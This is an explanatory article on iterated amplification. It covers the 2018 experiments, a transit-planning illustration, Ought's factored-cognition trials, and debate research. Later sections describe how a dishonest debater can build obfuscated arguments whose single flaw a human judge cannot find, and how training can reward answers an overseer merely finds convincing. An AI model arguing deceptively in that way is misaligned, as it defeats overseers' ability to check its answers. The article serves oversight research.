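Evans and colleagues give a simpler rule, from the standard dynamic programming method for this problem:

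min-dist(s, t) = min over all x with an edge to t of [min-dist(s, x) + dist(x, t)]

This method works backwards from the destination and compares every point that leads directly to it, while the 2018 version works forwards and compares only two candidates at a time. H therefore needs only a few subquestions per label, no matter how many neighbours a point has, but may need several attempts to find the best candidate.

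### An example with six edges

A graph with the edges A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, A→F and F→E has two routes from A to E, a long one through B, C and D and a short one through F.

Each round has two halves. H labels the first steps using distances that X learned in the previous round. Once X has learned those steps, H uses them to label longer distances.

| Round | Newly labelled pairs | Distance | What H relies on |
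|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, A to F, F to E | 1 | Lookups only |
| 2 | A to C, B to D, C to E, and A to E if H tries F | 2 | Distances of 1 |
| 3 | A to D, B to E | 3 | Distances of 2 |
| 4 | A to E, if X still starts with B | 4 | The distance of 3 from B to E |

Some pairs, such as E to A, have no route. No edge leaves E, so any first step X proposes fails the check, and H answers "?".

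Suppose X has learned to give B as the first step from A to E. X gives the distance from B to E as 3, so H labels the distance from A to E as 4. A route of that length exists, but it isn't the shortest. The next time the first-step question comes up, H happens to draw F as the other candidate. Edges lead from A to both B and F, so H asks X how far each is from E. X gives 3 for B and 1 for F, and H picks F. Once X has learned this, it gives F as the first step when H next works out the distance from A to E, and H labels that distance as 1 + 1 = 2.

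Nobody supplied the answer 2. H got there by comparing two distances that X had already learned from easier questions.

H won't draw F every time. If X always answers B, and H is equally likely to ask X again or to look up a random neighbour, then F comes up in only a quarter of attempts, and three quarters of the new labels are still B. An X that always gave the most common label would keep answering B, and the distance would stay at 4.

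Training gets past this if X instead varies its answers in the proportions it has learned. Suppose X answers F with probability p. The label is B only if both candidates are B, so the probability that the label is F is

1 − (1 − p)(3/4 − p/2)

Starting from p = 0, this gives 25%, then 53%, 77%, 92% and 98% in successive rounds, assuming X learns the proportions exactly. That may be why H sometimes asks X the same question twice, since asking again only helps if the answers can differ.

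Once H has compared all the neighbours and the distance labels have stopped changing, the labels are correct for every pair of points with a route between them. Each distance above 1 is then one more than the distance from the best neighbour, so taking the suggested first step repeatedly lowers the distance by 1 each time until it reaches 1. H only answers 1 after looking up a real edge, so every label is the length of a real route. If a shorter route existed, some point on it would have a better neighbour than the one H chose, but H has already compared them all. If X answered "7" to every question about distance, the labels would change, because H would label neighbours 1 and other points 8.

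Each round adds only one step, so progress is slower than with permutations, where each round doubled the highest power that X could handle. This probably matters little in the largest graphs tested, which had 64 points and 128 edges, because most routes are short when points have two outgoing edges on average. Still, the problem took more calls to H than any of the other four.

### Splitting up a comparison of transit designs

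The 2018 paper also sketches how a person might split a real task, the comparison of two designs for a public transit system. This was only an illustration, and nobody trained a model on it. In slightly shortened form, the questions are:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each design serve well or badly?
    - Which routes or groups of users does this affect?
    - What matters most to each group, such as reliability or cost, and how well does each design provide it?
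  - How many people could each design carry, and how many will use it?
    - How many people use transit now, and what is the trend?
    - What is the capacity on the main routes and at bottlenecks?
  - How well will each design perform?
    - How often will it be out of service or delayed?
    - What are the average speeds and waiting times?
    - What will it cost people to get between their stop and their door?
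- Which design costs less in total?
  - What are the costs other than money, such as damage to the landscape, disruption during construction and social consequences?
  - What will construction cost?
    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What will maintenance cost over time?
  - How should costs now count against costs later?
    - What are the interest rates on debt, and can the city borrow enough?
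    - What would the money earn elsewhere?
    - How much do people prefer benefits now to benefits later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

The paper doesn't split the last question any further, and the list ends with an ellipsis. Looking up random neighbours in the graph will eventually turn up every possible first step, but no such lookup turns up every risk of a transit design, so H has to think of the risks or rely on X to do so.

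A comparison of transit designs also leads to different kinds of questions, about interest rates, landscapes and bus delays, and X would have to become good at all of them. The 2018 problems, as Evans and colleagues point out, split into smaller instances of the same problem, so a question about a distance leads to questions about shorter distances.

### Combining the answers

For routes, H takes the smaller distance and adds one, which is provably right. Transit planners have no such rule for choosing a network. In Human Transit's *Basics*, the planner Jarrett Walker describes a fictional town with 18 buses. If the town puts all of them on its busiest streets, buses come often and many people ride, but some places have no service. If it spreads them over every street, everyone lives near a stop, but people wait so long that few ride. Both networks cost the same to run. Walker thinks "there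 is no technical answer" to which is better.

Suppose copies of X correctly predict that one design will carry 10,000 riders a day and put a stop near 60% of residents, while the other will carry 6,000 and put a stop near 95%. H still has to decide whether the wider coverage is worth 4,000 fewer riders a day, and more accurate predictions won't settle that.

Real towns have to make this decision too. According to Streetsblog (2013), Reno chose to devote 80% of its service to ridership and 20% to coverage, the most lopsided split Walker had seen. Walker never recommends a split, because he thinks a consultant shouldn't tell a community what it wants. A model trained on one overseer's labels could easily do that, because it would learn the overseer's preferred split along with the facts. H could reduce this problem by stating the town's chosen split in the question, at least for value judgments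 that H has noticed.

The United States government has an official way of combining such answers when it decides which transit projects to fund. The Federal Transit Administration rates projects on six criteria, including cost-effectiveness, land use and environmental benefits, each of which can have several parts. Access to essential services, for example, makes up 1.67% of the overall rating. These weights are policy choices, and they change. The agency's *Notice of Availability of Final Policy Guidance for the Capital Investment Grants* (2025) replaced the environmental measure for large projects. The old measure used changes in car travel and the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions. The new one depends only on whether the area meets certain air quality standards or has failed to meet them in the past.

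Sixteen respondents commented on the proposal and were about evenly split. Under the new measure, two designs for the same city would usually get the same environmental rating, even if their effects on emissions differed greatly. A model that had learned to combine answers from ratings under the old measure would now be applying a rule the agency had dropped. Neither version of the rule is correct in the way that adding one to a distance is.

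### Checking the answers at the bottom

The transit questions at the bottom of the tree also differ from lookups in a graph. A person could check some of the answers straight away, but many of them are predictions or value judgments:

| Question | Can a person check the answer? |
|---|---|
| How many people use transit now? | Mostly, with surveys and automatic counters |
| What is the capacity on the main routes? | Yes, from the timetable and the size of the vehicles |
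| What did comparable projects cost? | Yes, from records, though people may disagree about which projects are comparable |
| How will this project's costs differ? | Only after construction |
| How many people will use it? | Only after it opens |
| What will the social consequences be? | Only in part, even years later |
| How much do people prefer benefits now? | Surveys may help, but whose preferences should count is a value judgment |

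The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compares predictions with results for 29 projects that opened between 2007 and 2015. About 75% of them cost no more than the estimate in their grant agreement. Ridership was harder to predict, and came within 20% of the forecast for only 13 of the 27 projects that had one. The rail extension toward Dulles airport in Virginia was forecast to carry 69,600 trips per weekday but carried 32,100.

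The cost figures probably make the task look easier than it is, because sponsors sign a grant agreement only after choosing a design, and someone comparing two designs would have only the estimates made before then. In an earlier study of 21 projects, summarised by the Federal Transit Administration, costs exceeded the estimates in the grant agreements by 6% on average. They were 40% above the estimates made while planners were still comparing alternatives, partly because of one very expensive project.

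Splitting the ridership question into parts doesn't necessarily help. In half of the 14 projects that missed their forecasts by more than 20%, the assumptions about population and other demographics were wrong. In three, transit agencies had not made the changes to bus services that the forecast assumed. A careful overseer might well ask about both, but the answers would still be predictions. *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), by the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, mentions two later projects whose ridership was about 30% below forecast because of overly optimistic assumptions. The pandemic then reduced ridership on all eight projects that GAO reviewed, and no reasonable set of subquestions would have led an overseer to predict that.

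Even so, these forecasts contain some information, and each round of training needs only a small improvement. The average project in the 2021 study reached 92% of its forecast ridership. But errors of 20% or more make it hard to choose between two designs whose forecasts differ by 10%.

Forecasts have improved since the agency's 1990 study, in which the average project reached only 42% of its forecast. The Federal Transit Administration attributes this partly to experience with completed projects and to a switch from forecasting 20 years ahead to forecasting the opening year. Learning from outcomes is still slow. An opening-year forecast typically looks five to ten years ahead, and sponsors measure the results two years after opening. This fits the ten-year delay that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The agency's four studies, published over three decades, cover 81 projects in total, far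 too few to train a model on outcomes alone.

Planners sometimes replace a question whose answer is hard to predict. The agency now requires a forecast of how many people would use the project under current conditions, so nobody has to predict how the population will change. In Human Transit's *Just “Prioritize Ridership”*, Walker calls ridership "not very predictable" and explains that Walker's firm prioritizes access to opportunity instead. This is roughly the number of jobs and other useful places people can reach in a reasonable time, which a planner can calculate from a map and a timetable.

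An overseer could also substitute access for ridership, and the questions at the bottom of the tree would then be more like lookups in a graph. Walker argues that access is the foundation of ridership and matters for other reasons too, so it may be a good substitute. But it is still a proxy, and a model very good at finding designs with high access could choose one that few people use.

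## What did the 2018 experiments show?

Christiano and colleagues chose problems with exact answers, which excluded forecasts and value judgments. OpenAI considered tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype, and postponed using a real person because that would add complications. The experiments tested only whether a model can learn as well from labels it helps to make as from true answers, assuming the rules for splitting questions and combining answers are correct.

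### Five tasks

In each task, X received a list of facts, called the context, and answered questions about it. One task involved permutations and another involved finding shortest routes.

Another task was sequential assignments, in which X works out the value of a variable from a list of definitions. The context also includes a table for a function f, which turns any two numbers from 1 to 8 into a third. Suppose the definitions are a := 3, b := 5, c := f(a, b) and d := f(c, a). To find d, H looks up its definition, asks X for the values of c and a, and then looks up f for those values. The full-size task had 64 variables. Eight had fixed values, and each of the others depended on two earlier ones.

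In wildcard search, the context assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. X must add the values of all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where an asterisk stands for either digit. This pattern matches 16 strings, and a pattern of six asterisks matches all 64. H replaces the first asterisk with 0 and then with 1, asks X about the two new patterns, and adds the answers.

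In union find, the context is a set of points joined into separate groups, each with one labelled point. X has to give the label of a given point's group. H asks X for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks for the label of that point's group. As with routes, X also learns to answer questions about distance.

A hand-written program replaced the human overseer in every experiment. X was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with six layers for reading the context and three for answering questions about it. The layer sizes imply roughly 30 million parameters. Evans and colleagues point out that Christiano's team trained a separate X for each task. For comparison, the team also trained models on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning.

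### Starting with small contexts

Each task has a size, such as the number of points in the graph. The maximum size in training started at 8 and rose, up to 64, whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the labels it was training on. Labels of "?" didn't count toward the 85%, because X can learn to predict them without learning the task. About half the contexts had the current maximum size, and the rest ranged from 8 up to that maximum.

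A schedule like this, from easier to harder examples, is called a curriculum. It is separate from the rounds of amplification. Even the smallest permutations, with 8 items, came with questions about powers up to 63, so X had to build up from low powers to high ones.

Supervised learning also needed a curriculum, because learning the tasks without one would have taken unreasonably long even with true answers. The threshold did not indirectly reveal the true answers to amplification, since it measured X's agreement with the amplified system's labels, whether or not they were correct. For a real task, somebody would have to find a small version equivalent to size 8, perhaps the bus network of a very small town.

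### Nearly as good as true answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the models on contexts that were not used in training. A third of these contexts had size 8, a third had size 64, and the rest were spread evenly in between. On all five tasks, amplification came close to supervised learning, and at worst it needed modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, but this did not lengthen training because a second process made labels while X trained.

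OpenAI describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not surpassing it. Supervised learning trains directly on the true answers, so it is a rough upper limit on what amplification could achieve in these experiments.

The result is still informative, because the training loop could have failed even with correct rules. X helped to make its own labels, so training might have cycled without improving or never got past the easiest questions. Neither happened in the five tasks, which had fairly different rules.

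### Queries and labels

Supervised learning took tens of millions of true answers. The number of queries to H was far smaller:

| Task | Queries to H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Queries to H and true answers provide different information, so we can't conclude from their numbers that amplification needs thousands of times less data. A true answer gives the value of s^7(1), while a query to H shows how to get that value from questions about third powers. The queries train only H', which has just a few rules to learn.

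X still trains on a very large number of labels. Runs lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with 64 or 128 questions per context by the end of training. At 64 questions per context, 100,000 batches contain 320 million questions. X trained on each label about ten times, so that would be around 32 million different labels, or somewhat fewer because the early contexts were smaller. H' and X generated nearly all of these labels.

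Neither count includes primitive questions, and making tens of millions of labels must have taken many millions of them. Answering them took almost no effort in these experiments, because a program could look up the answers in the context. If a person had to answer them, as with deciding whether a line in a log file is suspicious, the work would far exceed 7,000 queries. A model would also have to learn to answer these questions, which is what OpenAI means by training first on small subtasks that people demonstrate.

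The tasks also differed in how much H' had to learn. Permutations, assignments and wildcards each have one or two fixed rules and took at most 10,000 queries. Union find and shortest path took at least twice as many, probably because they involve several kinds of question and H sometimes has to choose between candidates.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries, since predicting what a person would ask might take a high-quality language model. They still expect splitting to be much easier to learn than the whole task, because splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without X. This is a good argument that splitting is easier to perform, but it doesn't show how many examples a model needs to learn it. A program that splits powers only has to check whether the exponent is odd, while a planner may draw on years of experience to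 choose subquestions.

### Accuracy at each depth

For permutations, Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy separately for each band of powers, from 2–3 up to 32–63. The amplified system soon answered almost every question about squares and cubes correctly, since these take only lookups. In every band, X learned by imitating the amplified system and was always a little less accurate.

The amplified system's accuracy in one band was slightly lower than X's accuracy in the band below, because a correct label depends on several correct answers from X. Suppose X gets 99% of third powers right and its mistakes are independent. Both subanswers for a seventh power are then right about 98% of the time. X imitates those labels imperfectly, so it is slightly less reliable on seventh powers than on third powers, and the decline continues up to the 63rd power.

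X's accuracy also followed a sawtooth pattern, falling each time the curriculum introduced larger permutations and then recovering. The labels for higher powers must have become worse during each drop too, because they depended on X's answers. This is some evidence that the loop can tolerate temporarily worse labels, at least when the rules for making them are right and lookups keep supplying correct facts.

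### What the simplifications take away

Christiano and colleagues list four ways they simplified the problem. The biggest simplification was using a program instead of a person. They say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy ways people might do it. The program applied its rules without mistakes and never had to decide what mattered. Each fact in a context was a string of two to eight symbols, so the experiments did not test ordinary language either. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without true labels when the splitting is correct, but they provide no evidence about human overseers or disputed values.

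The team also chose problems that a computer can solve directly, so they could measure exactly how often X was right. This made the experiments more convincing in one respect. But the team also relied on true answers indirectly. They chose the learning rate and some other training settings in early supervised experiments, and added one component to the network because it had improved performance there. On a task without true answers, developers would have to take these settings from other tasks, and would have no supervised model to compare theirs with.

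Training X only by imitation weakens the stability result less, but the experiments don't show whether the loop is also stable when X learns from the overseer's approval.

The team also simplified the problem by starting with a suitable distribution of questions, D. A person's subquestions may change as X improves, so the designer of a real system would probably have to keep revising D during training. None of the five tasks tested whether D can be revised without leaving gaps.

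### Has anyone repeated it at a larger scale?

In October 2018, OpenAI was working on scaling the method to more interesting and realistic problems. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 experiments as the only published implementation of IDA, and said there was no published research on natural-language tasks. Christiano later released the code with a warning not to expect it to run, but others got it working. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports a rerun with a smaller model, as part of a project on overseers that make mistakes.

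Nobody appears to have since published a larger version of the full method, in which an overseer splits the questions and the model learns without true answers to the harder ones. Several later experiments use parts of this method.

In the closest work, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) taught a language model to add long numbers. The model had 582 million parameters, about twenty times as many as the 2018 model. It learned a slow method and a fast one. In the slow method, it adds the last digits and removes them, so 141 + 123 becomes a final digit of 4 and the smaller problem 14 + 12. In the fast method, it gives the whole sum at once. A program supplied correct examples of both methods for numbers of up to six digits, and after that the model made all its own training data.

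To label an eight-digit sum, the model simplifies it to a seven-digit problem and guesses the answer, then keeps simplifying and guessing again. The most common guess becomes the label, and the model trains to give it directly. Simplifying corresponds to amplification, and training corresponds to distillation. The model reached 29-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy before accumulated errors ended the process.

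It may have stopped partly because Zhang and Parkes's model was given correct simplifications only for short numbers and had to extend them to longer ones on its own, so it could make mistakes in splitting problems as well as in answering them. In the 2018 experiments, the hand-written rules were correct for every power, and H' could keep learning from them throughout training.

A model can sometimes move on to harder problems without splitting them into easier ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 14 million parameters on correct answers to small problems. The networks then answered slightly larger problems directly and trained on their own answers. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, this method took them from 16 digits to 100.

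When training on mazes started from true examples with paths of up to nine steps, the labels got worse with each round until training collapsed. When Lee and colleagues trained three networks separately and kept only the answers on which all three agreed, the networks learned to find paths of up to 30 steps. The 2018 experiments on shortest routes worked without such a vote, perhaps because H built each answer from shorter ones and checked the first step with a lookup. The comparison is loose because the tasks and training also differed in many other ways.

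More recent proposals tend to bring back an outside check. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) present a plan inspired by iterated amplification but report no experiments. They think it is hard to scale human task-splitting to complex tasks, so a model would learn to split the tasks instead, and a separate program would check whether the complete solution is correct.

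In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to divide tasks among copies of themselves. Before handing over a subtask, the model writes weighted criteria for success, then uses them to score the copy's work. The subtask scores thus come from the model, as the labels did in 2018. But the score for the whole task comes from the environment, and the model learns to write better criteria by comparing them with outcomes judged by a program or another model. On two benchmarks set in text-based environments, the method beat earlier training methods for such agents by an average of about 5 and 13 percentage points. These gains are little evidence of how well training would work without an outside score, because the agents had one from the start.

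## Can real tasks be split into parts that people can judge?

In the 2018 experiments, a program split every question correctly. Christiano and colleagues thought people could probably do something similar for real tasks, but left a convincing demonstration to future work. Their key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy.

They think this is easier than running a team of people. The copies don't have to work at the same time, so each step of a task can depend on the one before. They also expect training to give the copies no goal except answering the question in front of them, so the overseer wouldn't have to deal with office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations have all these problems and still often outperform individuals.

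### How much has to be true

This is a modest assumption for a single round. Someone who gives each chapter of a long report to a different copy of a careless model will probably find more mistakes than one copy reading the whole report. But the assumption has to hold again in every later round, when X is more capable and harder to improve on. If the first round made X 10% better, the second made it 5% better, and the percentage kept halving, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

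Factored cognition is the much stronger hypothesis that people could do difficult thinking as many small and mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a nonprofit that set out to test the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, with help from 100 assistants who are fast copies of you and also have 15 minutes each. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own. That makes 10,100 assistants and more than 2,500 hours of work, but nobody has more than 15 minutes to learn anything.

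Which of the two matters more depends on how much knowledge X starts with. In 2018, X started with none, so it had to build up everything from the overseer's rules and lookups. A language model already has a great deal of knowledge before amplification begins, so even a few rounds of modest improvement could be useful, whether or not factored cognition is true.

A chess game from 1999 shows why it helps to distinguish the two. Garry Kasparov won an online game against "The World", a large group of amateurs who coordinated with help from stronger players. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety, takes this as a sign that good heuristics matter more than many people working in parallel. That is some evidence against factored cognition, at least for chess. But the game doesn't test the weaker assumption, which compares a group with one of its own members, because it doesn't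 show whether the amateurs played better together than they would have alone.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought used people in place of copies of X, and didn't train a model on their answers. The experiments therefore tested only the splitting.

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or pass subquestions on to others. Ought (2018) reports that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It hesitated to draw conclusions but said that, if pressed, it would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor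 surprisingly hard".

A second experiment dropped the tree of subquestions. Participants worked on programming puzzles in a relay, each spending ten minutes before handing their notes to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they took 281 turns on 40 puzzles and solved four.

That result is only limited evidence against factored cognition, because each puzzle got only about 70 minutes of work in total, including the time each newcomer spent reading the notes. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles on their own either, and Ought had no comparison group of people working alone for the same total time. Some puzzles did have parts that could be worked on separately. In a discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one participant recalls a puzzle that needed a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of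 the puzzle.

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and judgments about which answer is better can serve as a reward for training. Ought had also found that splitting any interesting task required extremely large trees of subtasks.

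In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly, while the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which went to a new judge who chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

These trees also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and had given up hoping that good strategies would emerge as participants tried to win.

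The last of these experiments was simpler and gave the clearest numbers. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about each one. They supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims backed by their own quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the method accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

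Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments. The table shows the results with the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

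Breaking the argument into steps helped the judges reject false claims without rejecting every true one. However, Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and two other reasonable choices reduced the accuracy with subclaims to 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed a lot about individual steps. The results don't show whether subclaims were better than quotations alone. That comparison matters most for amplification, because deeper trees are supposed to work better than shallow ones.

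Some of the mistakes came from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Readers of the whole review could tell this from remarks scattered through it, but no short quotation made it clear. Other reviewers praised a film over a whole paragraph without writing any single sentence that was very positive. Ought expected larger trees and other kinds of evidence to help, but had not tested this.

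The forum post *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* describes Ought's attempts at factored cognition as a failure that made many people pessimistic. It also offers the reply that Ought focused on pieces people could complete quickly, which IDA doesn't require. "Failure" is stronger than anything in Ought's own reports, which call the experiments exploratory. The reply seems right, though limited. A copy of X could spend the equivalent of several days on one subquestion, and an hour with ten volunteers can't show what a tree of thousands of people could do.

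But Ought chose small pieces because recording what people do in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to turn thinking into training data. If each piece takes a specialist several days, people can provide far fewer examples, and judging whether a piece was done well becomes hard again. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against factored cognition and hardly any evidence against the weaker assumption, but they suggest that splitting ordinary reading into very small pieces is slow and loses information.

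### Translation, data and insight

Some tasks seem hard to split even with unlimited time. Suppose everyone in the tree speaks only English and they need to work out what a French sentence means. With a good dictionary and grammar, they could probably do it piece by piece. But suppose they have only a huge collection of French books and another of English books, with no translations among them. A neural network can learn to translate from such data, because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar patterns in both languages. The English speakers would have to do this learning explicitly, through questions and answers.

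They could divide the French books into two halves, ask for the relevant statistics of each half, and combine them. This worked well in the 2018 wildcard task because each half could be summarized by a single number. Here, the summary of each half might be a table of how often every word appears near every other word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would have 2.5 billion entries.

Christiano came to see this as the big problem with learning inside the tree. The intermediate results may be too large for the model to memorize and too complex for it to recompute whenever someone asks about them. Without those results, the overseer can't justify the final translation.

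Starting with a language model that already knows French only partly solves the problem. The model can supply a translation, but an overseer who speaks only English can't build a label for it from the answers to easier questions. Asking what each word means produces more answers the overseer can't check.

In 2021 comments, Christiano recalled discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016 and hoping then that the learning could happen inside the HCH tree. Until mid-2017, Christiano still found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018, months before the paper on the five tasks came out, Christiano thought the method needed more fundamental additions.

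One possibility was to use amplification only for what Christiano called an "enlightened prior", a considered judgment of which explanations are plausible before looking at the data. For example, English speakers could judge whether a proposed French grammar looks like the grammar of a human language, and a separate process could measure how well it fits the books. Christiano later worked on a version of this idea called imitative generalization. In 2021 he still didn't think the original approach was obviously unworkable, and said nobody had written up a very clean argument against it.

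Sudden insight is a different kind of difficulty, which *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* illustrates with the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. (To "epistemically dominate" someone means, roughly, to know everything relevant that they know.) A friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. What are n and x?

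The two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. A tree of people could try every possible n with about 450 small questions and find that house 204 on a street of 288 works, because both sides of the equation equal 41,616. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems. The tree could easily check the answer to this one, but its search would not lead it to the more general solution.

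A reader replying to the Ramanujan post argues that Ramanujan's thinking was probably not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's Fields medallists could imitate him too. That may be true, but a tree of ordinary people would first have to match the Fields medallists. It might do this by working out how their insights arise and reproducing the process in small steps. Christiano assumed, for the sake of argument, that HCH could do this kind of thing with only modestly more effort. But working out why an unfamiliar computation gives good answers can take far more effort than running it.

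### Flaws that nobody can find

A tree can also go wrong even when people can judge each step well. Researchers found this while testing debate, a related method in which two AI systems defend different answers and a person picks the winner. The debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, following only one branch, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle.

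In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report on debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A version in pure logic shows how such an argument works. Suppose F is false, and A is an unrelated statement that seems about 50% likely and that nobody can easily settle. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

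- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so one must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. The honest debater knows this but can only guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater can then use further uncertain statements to split each claim in two, and each time, exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge who checked 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it.

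The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps seem correct whenever anyone checks them. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify the obfuscated arguments but found no reliable one. Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long, and often required the judge to be at least 99% confident about individual steps.

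They think the problem may also be an important limitation for amplification. The equivalent there is splitting a question into subquestions that include some X doesn't know how to answer. One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose an overseer doesn't know about the test, and divides the possible sizes of the smallest factor into 1,000 ranges that are equally likely to contain it. X's best guess for each range is that the factor isn't there, which is right for 999 of the 1,000 ranges. If the overseer combined these answers, they would wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

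The overseer in this example chose a bad way to split the question, though nobody was trying to mislead them. They would have to unpack the whole tree to be sure of telling a bad split from a good one. The risk could grow if X also starts choosing the subquestions, as Christiano and colleagues suggested it eventually might, or if training rewards X for answers that the overseer finds convincing.

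Before this, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate and amplification could verify any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps people can understand, even if the whole argument was far too long to write down. The mathematical results behind that hope assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the length matters because a computation can be short in a form that an AI system can judge but impossibly long in a form that people can judge, so the debaters can explore only part of it.

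Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it's short enough for people to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident, even if the expert can't turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

### A partial answer

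*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the same result as checking everything, but expresses optimism about a new set of rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published these rules soon afterwards in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives a probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it's too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

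Suppose an argument has 100 independent subclaims that must all be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. When an argument is obfuscated, the estimator can rate every subclaim at 99%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any of these estimates is unreasonable, and so loses.

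Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only by splitting the problem into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The first preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects.

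An honest prover therefore also loses if its only argument is like the one with 100 subclaims, even when every subclaim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones, and they think rejecting both is safer. They also think people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments.

This makes debate safer against obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't recover the true conclusions that Barnes and Christiano had hoped to verify. How much that matters depends on how often important questions have stable arguments. A forecast of construction costs might have one if several independent estimates roughly agree, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be correct is not stable. Iterated amplification has no estimator, but an overseer could do something similar by asking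 X for probabilities instead of plain answers and looking for independent lines of evidence.

### Would HCH reason well?

Training by imitation approximates HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves. If HCH reasons badly, better training won't help. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, responded to a claim that Christiano's approach looked more promising than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's formal research on reasoning. Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because it was less mature and fewer people had criticized it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as the institute's research. This was a good reason to discount the early optimism, though not an argument that HCH would fail. The translation problem and obfuscated arguments later turned out to be more serious than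 Christiano had first thought.

A more specific doubt is about how much each person in the tree gets to read. Very short questions are safer because researchers can study in advance how people respond to them, and a short message leaves less room for manipulation. But someone who sees only a few words at a time can't use much judgment and may just follow a manual. The researchers who write the manual then have to anticipate every important problem in reasoning, which learning from people was supposed to avoid.

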